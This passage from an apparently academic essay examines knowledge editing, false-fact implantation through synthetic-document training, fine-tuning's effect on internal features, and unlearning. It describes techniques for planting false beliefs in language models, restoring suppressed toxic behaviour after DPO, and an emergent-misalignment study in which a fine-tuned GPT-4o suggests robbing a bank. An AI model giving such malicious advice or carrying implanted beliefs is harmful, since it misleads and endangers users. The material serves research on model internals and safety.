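Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the pattern more systematically. They collected edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 randomly chosen facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, and wrote test questions for each using a public database. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the brother should also have Prince as a sibling, and Prince should still have the same mother. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that the network had answered correctly before the edit.

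The edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. For example, a fact edited under "Prince" usually also changed under "Prince Roger Nelson". This suggests that the edit attached to something the names have in common, as one would expect if the network had a new belief about one person, although part of the effect may come from the word "Prince" appearing in both names.

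The other results were much worse. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on GPT-2 XL, the network correctly gave logical consequences of the edit, such as that Prince is the new brother's sibling, in 26.5% of cases. It correctly combined the new fact with another fact in about 38%. For facts about Prince that the edit should not have changed, such as who his mother is, it was right in only 37.6% of cases, though it had answered them correctly before the edit. If a person forgot most of what she knew about Prince on hearing that he had another brother, we might doubt that she was still thinking about him.

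A network that answers wrongly after an edit may still hold the old information. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on GPT-2 XL. In 27% of them the network gave the answer that had been right before the edit, in 31% it abstained with a phrase such as "unknown", and in 42% it produced something wrong or unrelated. They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The network could therefore infer many consequences of the new fact from the prompt that it missed when the fact was edited into its weights.

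Even a successful edit can leave a network giving inconsistent answers. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so changing how the network completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes the reversed sentence. An edited network could answer "Kraków" when asked for Poland's capital and still complete "Warsaw is the capital of" with "Poland".

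All these networks are old and small, and Cohen and colleagues found that ROME scored higher on larger ones. But prompt-based tests can understate an edit's side effects. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) measures how states and answers shift in a controlled neighbourhood around an edited fact, and finds drift that the usual test questions miss.

People also disagree about what else an edit should change, such as whether Warsaw would still be the largest city if Kraków were the capital. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists the unknown consequences of edits among twelve open problems and questions the assumption that language models have editable beliefs at all. The lost facts about Prince's mother are therefore clearer evidence of damage than a failure to draw a debatable consequence.

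### Whether the old fact is still there

Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to choose where to edit. They add noise to the subject's name so that the network no longer produces the answer, then restore the original internal state at one place and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a large effect. This seemed to show that the feed-forward modules there store the fact, and that an edit works by rewriting it.

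Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well an edit at that layer works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly, edited each one at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, where people usually edit this model, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The editing method ROME worked very well at every layer they tried except the last, even at layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

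One hypothesis is that an edit in one layer can override information that the network accumulates in others. Other layers may still supply the old answer, such as "Warsaw", while the new value outweighs them. The network would then keep the basis for both answers, and circumstances would determine which one it gives, so the edit would not have replaced one belief with another.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that networks edited by several methods scored almost perfectly on the standard questions but often failed when the same questions appeared in contexts designed to undermine the edit. Giving the new answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that the old fact has gone, although these failures don't show that it survives in any particular layer.

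### Thousands of edits

The small errors in the France example add up if engineers keep editing the same network. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that networks edited many times declined slowly and then suddenly collapsed. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, the collapse began after about 1,400 edits. A single "disabling edit" could make ROME fail much sooner. But *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that a revised implementation preserved the network's other abilities over long series of edits, so some of the early failures came from the original implementation.

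Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict the correction to directions that the protected facts don't use. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of facts to preserve, and let $P$ be a matrix that removes from the correction everything that responds to those keys, so that $PK_0 = 0$. If $\Delta$ is the change to the weights, then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

and the protected keys retrieve exactly what they did before. In the two-dimensional example, protecting France leaves only the direction $(0.8,-0.6)$ free. The smallest correction that still gives Poland its new value is then the same one that the better choice of $C$ produced. If the engineers also wanted to protect Germany, with a key of $(0.8,0.6)$, no direction would be left and they couldn't edit Poland at all. A real module has thousands of dimensions, but Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts.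 They therefore treat directions that the protected keys hardly use as free, which makes the guarantee approximate.

Researchers made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for edited facts. It also shows how often the right answer still had the higher probability for similar, unedited subjects. Each test compares two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

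| | New answer preferred (%) | Similar subjects still right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is far better than the older methods, but it still damaged many neighbouring facts. Fang and colleagues also compared the internal states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after editing. On a two-dimensional plot, the states shifted noticeably with the other methods and hardly at all with AlphaEdit. The plot shows that the overall distribution of states kept its shape, but it wouldn't reveal whether the states for, say, Poland and Peru had changed places.

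In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, the preference for new answers had fallen to between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested. At 10,000, it had recovered to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3, but it had not recovered in the other two. They think the method may run out of free directions, and they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. A fixed supply of directions doesn't easily explain the recovery, so a measurement error seems about as likely. The method also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two models with somewhat different designs. The edited networks often produced incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine why.

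The number of edits may matter less than how engineers make them. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), a version of Llama 3 still works after 10,000 edits if engineers calculate them all together, but not if they apply them one after another with existing methods. The paper also proposes a sequential procedure that produces, at every step, exactly the same weights as calculating all the edits so far together. It is therefore implausible that a long series of replacement steps destroys content merely because it is long.

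Theories of content differ on what a collapsed network's states represent. Each edited matrix is still largely a copy of the one before, so on a theory of selected function, the states may keep their old contents and misrepresent almost everything. If content requires that the network can use the states, little content may be left.

### Implanting a fact with documents

Engineers can also train the network on text in which the new fact is true, instead of calculating a new value. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with putting the fact in the prompt. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Some were plausible reports of recent events, and others were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To train the model on each fact, they had a language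 model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested whether the network used the fact in tasks that never mentioned it. For example, they checked whether a network taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would set that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Document training and prompting both passed these tests for most facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. Prompted networks often dropped the fact when the researchers told them that someone had trained them on something false, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Networks trained on documents mostly kept all but the least plausible facts.

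AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage here because it needs single sentences with one subject and one object. The researchers had to break a description several paragraphs long into many small edits. Its poor results still suggest that a set of altered associations doesn't easily form one coherent belief.

The trained network, by contrast, behaves much as if its belief about cakes had changed. It applies the new temperature to ovens, recipes and safety rules, which would be hard to explain if its internal states about cakes had come to represent something else. The gravity case is less clear, because the network used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could recognise the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

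Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish the network's states for true and false statements. After either document training or prompting, these probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true. Since prompted networks abandoned the same claims under pressure, passing this test doesn't establish a firm belief. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true ones implanted in the same way. The probes still detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

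One of the stricter probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the network may treat some implanted facts a little like parts of a story. In that case, editing would have changed neither its concept of gravity nor its considered view of gravity. But the probe also responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues rightly warn that a detectable difference in how the network represents implanted facts doesn't necessarily mean it disbelieves them.

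### What makes the new value a representation

The edited value $v^*$ raises the same problem for theories of selected function as a newly installed module does, because training has not preserved the value for its effects. Yet if an edit changes the stored location of the Louvre to Rome, we want to say that the network misrepresents where the Louvre is.

A derived function, which an item gets from the purpose of whoever or whatever made it, gives the theory a standard of failure, but the wrong one for truth. The engineers made $v^*$ so that the network would answer "Rome", so an edit that produced "Lima" would have failed. But researchers often test editing methods with deliberately false facts, and an edit that makes the network place the Louvre in Rome then does what they intended. If the purpose of the edit determined when the value was accurate, this false value would count as accurate.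 Engineers correcting an outdated fact do aim at truth, but then two numerically identical edits could differ in content because their makers had different intentions.

The later layers are a better source for the edited value's content. The engineers have not altered them, and the search selected $v^*$ for its effect on them. On Millikan's theory, the later layers' training determines what a value must correspond to, just as it does for a replaced module. If those layers learned to raise the probability of "Rome" in texts about something in Rome, the edited value is false in the Louvre case, regardless of what the engineers wanted.

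A derived function does help with Millikan's other requirement, that producer and consumer be designed to cooperate. The purpose of the search was to fit the new value to these particular later layers, and it did so. Derived function can therefore account for the cooperation, while the truth conditions come from the training of the later layers.

This solution works only if $v^*$ resembles the values that those layers learned to use, but the search requires only that it produce the right word. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) warns that edits may work through meaningless shortcuts like those used to fool image classifiers. In one of its examples, researchers edit a model to change an actress's mother tongue from French to English, and the edit fails when they negate the sentence. If $v^*$ is a shortcut, the later layers never learned to use anything like it, so their history gives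 it no content. The edit would then change the network's answer without giving it a new belief. AlphaEdit's weak results on indirect tasks fit this possibility, though they don't prove it. Researchers could investigate it by copying an edited value into other sentences and checking whether it behaves like a natural one.

Side effects are easier to classify. Nobody intended the France key to retrieve $(0,1.4)$, so that value has no derived function. But $W'$ is a copy of $W$ plus a correction, and training preserved $W$ partly because it helped to produce "Paris" for France. $W'$ inherits this function but does not perform it, so the theory implies, as it should, that the network now misrepresents France.

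Facts implanted by training on documents depend less on derived functions. Gradient descent kept the new weights because they helped predict the documents, so the resulting disposition has its own learning history. But the documents would have been the same whatever temperature cakes really need, so this history gives the network no new connection to baking. If the network's false belief is about cakes at all, it is because the belief uses internal states for cakes that earlier training had already shaped.

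## What fine-tuning does to existing representations

Training a network on documents about a new oven temperature is fine-tuning on a small scale. Companies fine-tune on a much larger scale, for example to turn a network that continues text into a chat model that answers questions. They rarely target a particular internal state, so any effect on the Poland state is usually a side effect. Fine-tuning can also change what counts as success for the whole network, which a swap or an edit doesn't normally do. If a state's content depends on what counts as success, fine-tuning could change that content even if the state's numbers stay the same.

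### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

In full fine-tuning, every weight starts from its pre-trained value and then follows the gradient of the new loss. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains far fewer numbers. Engineers freeze each pre-trained matrix $W_0$ that they want to adapt and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is small. For example, a feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 Medium contains 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million. With $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together contain 40,960 weights, about 1% of that number. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the network behaves as before until training begins. A ROME edit has the same form with $r = 1$.

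The new loss $L$ changes only $A$ and $B$, through the gradients

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

Fine-tuning leaves $W_0$ unchanged, even if it suits the new task badly. If an input $x$ is at right angles to every row of $A$, then $BAx = 0$ and the matrix's output for $x$ is the same as before. For other inputs, $BA$ adds a correction. Corrections in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so the Poland state can point in a new direction even though the pre-trained weights are unchanged.

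In full fine-tuning, a weight may keep its value because changing it would have raised the new loss, or because changing it would have made no difference. In LoRA, the original weights keep their values because engineers froze them, so their staying the same is no evidence that they help with the new task. But a disposition of the whole network that lasts through LoRA training may last partly because of its results, since the trained update $BA$ could have counteracted the frozen weights if they handled, for example, questions about Poland badly. The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA therefore matters more to a theory that assigns functions to individual weights than to Shea's, which starts from the tasks of the whole system.

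### Circuits that stay in use

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple task to compare fine-tuning with and without LoRA. The network reads a description of the contents of seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and has to complete "Box F contains the". The paper studies Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Two of these had trained on the same arithmetic problems, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it, and both had become better at tracking what each box contained.

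To find the parts responsible, the researchers replaced the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from a scrambled text, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B this way. Each attention module contains several heads, which separately bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers then fixed the output of each remaining head at its average, left the feed-forward modules alone, and tested the same 72 heads in all four networks.

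| Network | Further training | Whole network (%) | The 72 heads alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full | 82 | 72 |

Guessing a box at random would give 14% accuracy, and random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The original heads therefore still account for most of the performance after fine-tuning, and they do the task better than they did in Llama-7B. Other heads also contribute. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic networks from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones.

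Prakash and colleagues also found that the heads carry the same kind of information before and after fine-tuning. They changed the texts in one respect at a time and found that the heads pass on where in the text the relevant box appears, rather than its label or contents. They then copied activations from the fine-tuned networks into Llama-7B, which did better on the task as a result. Unlike stitching, this involved no trainable layer in between, so Llama-7B's later layers could use the copied states as they were. If fine-tuning had rotated the states, the transfer would have failed. This is good evidence that fine-tuning preserved both the states that carry the information and the way the network uses them.

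The arithmetic problems contained no boxes, so fine-tuning never gave the network feedback on this task. On a selected-function theory, the states that track a box's position still get their function from pre-training, and the improvement was a by-product of fine-tuning.

Other training works against what a state does. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 Medium to produce less abusive text. They wrote the output of a feed-forward module as a sum,

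$$F(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i),$$

in which each $v_i$ is a fixed list of weights that makes certain words more likely, and $k_i$ determines which inputs activate it. With the help of a probe that recognised abusive comments, they found vectors $v_i$ that promote insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these from the residual stream made the network's output noticeably less toxic.

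They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a network on pairs of continuations. If $y_+$ is the harmless continuation in a pair, $y_-$ the toxic one, and $s$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log s\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)\right].$$

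Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the network now gives to a continuation, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. The old network thus affects the new one by supplying both its starting weights and the probabilities that training compares its own with.

After DPO, the average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet all the weights, including the toxic vectors, were almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their old values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the residual stream, which now activated the toxic vectors much less. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the vectors instead of removing them, and they could restore the old behaviour without retraining the network. They suspect that DPO makes many small changes because it penalises departures from the old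 network. In a 2023 study they cite as a contrast, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned networks on synthetic tasks without such a penalty and found that this mainly added a "wrapper" in the late layers.

The toxic vectors seem to have kept their old role, since they still promote the same words when activated. Fine-tuning changed how often they activate. But these networks are small and old, and each study followed a single ability.

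### Old dictionaries in new networks

A sparse autoencoder allows a broader comparison. It is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each state as a sum of a few of them. In a common version,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec},$$

where $x$ is the state, TopK sets all but the $K$ largest numbers to zero, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z$ records how active each feature is. If fine-tuning replaced the old features with new ones, a dictionary learned from the base network, meaning the network before fine-tuning, should describe the chat version badly.

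Fine-tuning mostly leaves existing representations intact. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took the chat version of Mistral-7B and replaced its middle-layer states with reconstructions from a dictionary (a sparse autoencoder, or SAE) trained on the base model. The network's predictions were almost as good as with a dictionary trained on the chat version. The same was true of a small Qwen model but not of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning. The researchers also had to leave out a few states with extremely large values, mostly at the start of a text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports the same contrast between Mistral-7B and Gemma 2B. Dictionaries for the later Gemma 2 models do transfer, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024).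 *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the result, except at the deepest layer, to Dream-7B, which produces text by filling in masked words.

Reporting these results as a share of the loss recovered makes them look stronger than they are, because that measure compares a dictionary with wiping out the layer completely. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq objects in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, his thread on the forum LessWrong, that almost anything does well by that comparison. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, the chat version of Mistral had a loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the layer wiped out. A dictionary that raised the loss to 2.57 would therefore count as recovering 90%, even though the network's uncertainty would rise from the equivalent of choosing between five or six equally likely tokens to choosing between thirteen. When a base dictionary and a chat dictionary do equally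 well, both may be missing the same part of the state, and fine-tuning may have altered that part.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the share of the variation between states that a base dictionary fails to explain, using six pairs of base and chat models with two to nine billion weights. This share rose by about 5% from web text to conversations, and by only another 2 to 3% from the base network to the chat network. For 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the cosine similarity between the two networks' states was below 0.9, yet the dictionary usually rebuilt even these chat states well enough to capture changes that the base states lacked. The small second increase was therefore not just a result of the two networks having nearly identical states. However, only 10 to 50% of the features active in either network were active in both. Galichin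 and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active, which they call feature drift.

They tested this on refusal, because the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests and the base version doesn't. Subtracting the chat network's average state for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones gives a direction that controls refusal. The researchers approximated this direction by combining the 64 features from the base dictionary that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat network. When they removed the combination from the chat network's states, the network mostly stopped refusing, and when they added it, the network refused about half of a set of harmless requests. The 64 features that responded most selectively in the base network had much weaker effects, and only five features were on both lists.

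Old features therefore contribute to the new behaviour. But the combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the real refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a different test and found a similarity of 0.86 for a base dictionary and 0.98 for one trained further on conversations. The base dictionary seems to miss something that fine-tuning introduced. *Gemma Scope* speculates that fine-tuning reweights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction.

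Feature drift also doesn't establish that the old concepts survived. Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries contain 65,536 directions for spaces of a few thousand dimensions, so they can approximate many states that were absent from their training data. And if a feature that used to respond to one type of text now responds to harmful requests, calling it an existing concept in a new context assumes that the direction kept its content even though its causes changed.

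### Looking for new features

A dictionary learned from the base network can't list features that exist only in the chat network. Researchers use crosscoders to look for these. A crosscoder describes the states of both networks with one list of activations $f_j$ but gives each network its own directions $d_j$:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

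Feature $j$ appears to be new if $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero while $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ is long. By this measure, 3,176 of the standard crosscoder's features were new in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of them were already in the base network.

One reason is that the standard crosscoder's training penalises long direction vectors, which can shrink a feature's vector to zero in the base network if the feature is weak there. The crosscoder can also describe the same thing with different features in the two networks. Minder and colleagues found pairs in which one feature seemed to have disappeared and another to have appeared, though both had exactly the same direction. To detect such cases, they calculated how much of a supposedly new feature best explains the base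 network's states and divided this by the amount that best explains the chat network's states. The ratio should be near zero for a really new feature and near one for a shared one.

They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features instead of penalising length. With it, they found more features that really were specific to the chat network, including some for false information, personal questions and several reasons for refusing. So fine-tuning does add features, but the first method greatly exaggerated how many.

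The two tools also define a feature's sameness before and after fine-tuning differently. Applying an old dictionary to a new network identifies a feature by its direction, even if it becomes active on different inputs. A crosscoder defines a shared feature as one that is active on the same inputs in both networks, so its direction can change. The number of features counted as surviving depends on which definition is used. Neither tool measures how later layers use the feature.

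In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers in a narrow field, such as car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated topics. When asked for quick ways to make money, for example, it suggested robbing a bank.

The researchers took a dictionary of 2.1 million features, learned from the network's states on pre-training text, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become on 44 test questions. They tested the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled the behaviour best. One of these, which they call the toxic persona feature, was active in all the misaligned networks. Adding its direction to the original network's states produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned network's states suppressed them.

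This dictionary, too, could only reveal old features, so the study doesn't rule out new ones. But the direction had matching effects in both networks, which suggests that the later layers still used it similarly. The misalignment was also easy to produce and undo. It appeared when training only scored the network's answers instead of supplying examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on a representation the network already had. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment.

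### The same state under a new standard

These studies compare the directions in two networks, the inputs that activate them and sometimes their effects. Two networks could match in all these respects and still differ in content if content depends on history. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes how this could happen, again using the example of Poland's capital moving to Kraków while most people go on writing "Warsaw". The network's old answer then still succeeds if its task is to predict the next token, but fails if its task is to answer truthfully.

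Williams follows Shea in using a network's training history to decide which task it has. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he holds that pre-training gives it only the task of predicting text, but that fine-tuning on ratings can give it the task of answering truthfully. Anyone who thinks that training on ratings can only give a network the task of matching the raters' beliefs would dispute the claim about fine-tuning.

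The same reasoning applies to a single network before and after fine-tuning. If the network already answers "Warsaw", the raters approve, and fine-tuning leaves every weight involved unchanged, then no dictionary, crosscoder or intervention could find a difference. But the answer now has to meet a different standard, and the Poland state may have gone from representing what a passage is about to representing the country. Real fine-tuning usually adjusts all the weights it trains slightly, but the tiny changes that Lee and colleagues measured suggest that the case isn't far-fetched.

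Training can give a disposition a new function without changing it, because feedback can maintain a disposition as well as create one. If the raters had rejected "Warsaw", the network would have stopped giving that answer, so the answer persists partly because of their approval. The case is less clear if no rater ever saw a question about Poland. The answer then has a new function only if answering factual questions is a single disposition, which the raters stabilised by judging answers about France and Japan. If answering questions about Poland is a separate disposition, the old standard still applies to it. Shea's theory has no rule for how finely to divide dispositions, and the content of most states in a chat model may depend on this division, because raters see only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

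A new task does not necessarily give a network's state new content, either. Williams points out that a pre-trained network might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For instance, it might imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting from the right capital and then moving away from it. In that case, its state was already about the country before fine-tuning. Conversely, a fine-tuned network might still rely only on which words occur together, and answer truthfully most of the time because those patterns usually match the facts.

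### Williams's test

To separate these possibilities, Williams proposes another kind of intervention. He assumes a theory on which a network's states represent a domain by mirroring the relations within it, provided that the mirroring helps to explain the network's success. Researchers would rearrange the states at some layer so that they match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely. Separately, they would rearrange them to match the patterns of which country and city names occur together. Let $S$ be the network's success, $c_{\text{world}}$ the first match and $c_{\text{text}}$ the second. The states are world-directed if

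$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial c_{\text{world}}} > \frac{\partial S}{\partial c_{\text{text}}},$$

and text-directed if the inequality is reversed. The test needs countries for which the two matches differ. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably occur more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals. For a network with only pre-training, $S$ is the probability of its answers in human text, and for one fine-tuned on ratings it is their truth.

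Chen and colleagues published the nearest existing experiment in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the states of two small language models, then moved the states towards or away from the correct coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams argues that the researchers should have scored the models on probability instead of truth, because the models had only been pre-trained. Williams also objects that they didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the match to patterns in text.

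The full test would be difficult to run because rearranging the states to fit the map better will usually also change how well they fit the text. Researchers would also first have to show that later layers respond to relations between states at all. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" is some evidence that they do for capitals. The test compares only candidates that somebody has thought of, so one of the two may win even if the network's states mirror something that matches no human concept.

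A more serious problem is that the choice of score can decide the result. Suppose most texts wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia. At a layer that directly controls the answer, moving the state towards Canberra makes the answer truer but less probable. Researchers would classify the same network's state as world-directed if they scored truth and as text-directed if they scored probability. Williams accepts that different standards can give different verdicts. That is the right result if training history determines the standard and the standard helps to determine content. But then the test can't provide independent evidence that fine-tuning changed the content, because the change is already built into the scoring.

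Results that go against the scoring would be more informative. If a pre-trained network predicted text better when an early layer matched the real map more closely, that would be hard to explain unless the network uses something like the map. If the same layer also passed the test after fine-tuning, there would be a good case that its states had been about the world throughout.

### Elephants, mice and Scrabble

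Fine-tuning can also keep the existing circuits that read a state and add new ones that use it differently. As an example, Bushnaq's thread describes a hypothetical network that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, with one dimension for each attribute, such as size or furriness. "Elephant" is then a particular combination of attributes. Some circuits respond to that combination and supply facts about elephants. Others respond to a single attribute, and the circuit for size may also be used for houses and economies. Bushnaq argues that different circuits can divide up the same state in different ways, so no single list of features describes what all of them use.

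A commenter then asks what would happen if engineers fine-tuned this network to learn which animals' names score highly in Scrabble. The network might add an attribute for high scores. An old circuit that supplies the fact that elephants are afraid of mice would still respond to the old combination of attributes, because the new training data contain nothing about fear. A circuit formed during fine-tuning would respond to the old combination plus the new attribute.

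To put numbers on this, let $e$ be the old elephant vector, with length 1, and let $u$ be the new attribute, at right angles to it and also of length 1. After fine-tuning, a typical text about elephants produces the state $e + 0.5u$. The old circuit measures how far a state points along $e$, and the new one takes the inner product of the state with $e + 0.5u$:

| State | Old circuit | New circuit |
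|---|---|---|
| $e + 0.5u$ | 1 | 1.25 |
| $e$ | 1 | 1 |

If the new circuit responds only at 1.1 or above, both circuits respond to the first state, but only the old one responds to the second. The second state might occur when a text describes a large grey animal with a trunk but never names it.

Bushnaq agrees that an interpretability tool would be bad if it treated the two circuits as using the same feature, but he says the problem isn't specific to his example. In any network, fine-tuning might shift the elephant direction slightly to avoid interference with new features, while old circuits might keep using the old direction. A base dictionary would probably label both states "elephant", so the transfer studies could easily miss this kind of division.

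The state may have one content, elephants, which the two circuits connect with different facts, just as a person who learns what "elephant" scores in Scrabble doesn't acquire a second concept of elephants. This interpretation is most plausible if the two circuits share a component that marks the state as being about elephants, whatever else is true of them. The commenter thinks an ordinary network would have such a component, whereas in Bushnaq's example "elephant" is only a set of attributes. Researchers could look for the component by removing what the two directions share and checking whether both circuits fail.

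On Millikan's theory, however, a representation's content depends on its consumer's function. The old circuit's function is to supply facts about elephants, so it succeeds if the text is about elephants, whichever words the text uses. The new circuit's function concerns the word "elephant", since only the word has a Scrabble score. If the text says "pachyderm" and the state makes both circuits respond, the old circuit may succeed while the new one fails. The new consumer therefore gives the state content about the word, while the old one gives it content about the passage's subject, or perhaps about the animals themselves.

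If a vehicle is a direction, these two contents don't conflict. The circuits use different directions, so one pattern of activations contains two vehicles, and each can have its own content. On this view, fine-tuning left the old representation unchanged and added another. But almost every circuit may use a slightly different direction, in which case the network had no single elephant representation even before fine-tuning. One could avoid this by grouping directions that are close together and have similar effects, but would then have to decide how close they must be.

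The answer is least determinate if both circuits use exactly the same direction, because one vehicle then has different accuracy conditions under two training histories. Shea already accepts that a history can fail to distinguish "power source" from "something worth reaching", but in that case both contents fit the same history equally well. Here each content fits only one part of the history. One option is to say that the state is accurate for one consumer and inaccurate for the other, which means giving up the idea that it has a single content. Another is to look for a reason to favour one of the histories. When a text is about elephants and uses the word, the two conditions agree, and the network's behaviour does not require choosing between them.

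With LoRA, a single matrix can contain two consumers of the same representation. Because $Wx = W_0x + BAx$, the frozen weights $W_0$ and the added weights $BA$ both act on the same state $x$. Pre-training determined how the frozen weights respond to it, fine-tuning determined how the added weights do, and the network sums the results. The larger circuits that Prakash and colleagues found after fine-tuning may be another case, with about a hundred new heads working alongside the original 72. Researchers could measure whether the new heads use the same directions as the old ones.

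## What unlearning removes and what it leaves

Unlearning trains a network further to remove something it has learned. If the target were everything it had learned about Poland, complete success would seem to require that none of its internal states still represent Poland. Most methods act only on the network's answers or on its activations at one layer, so researchers have to check its other states separately.

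### Raising the loss and misdirecting the activations

Engineers start with a forget set, which illustrates what the network should lose, and a retain set, which illustrates what it should keep. One family of methods raises the loss on the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a common version, gradient difference, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

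Both terms are ordinary prediction losses, but one has a minus sign, so each update makes the right answers about Poland less probable. The other term protects the network's other abilities. Related methods train the network to say "I don't know", or use its old answers as the rejected ones in pairs like those used for preference training.

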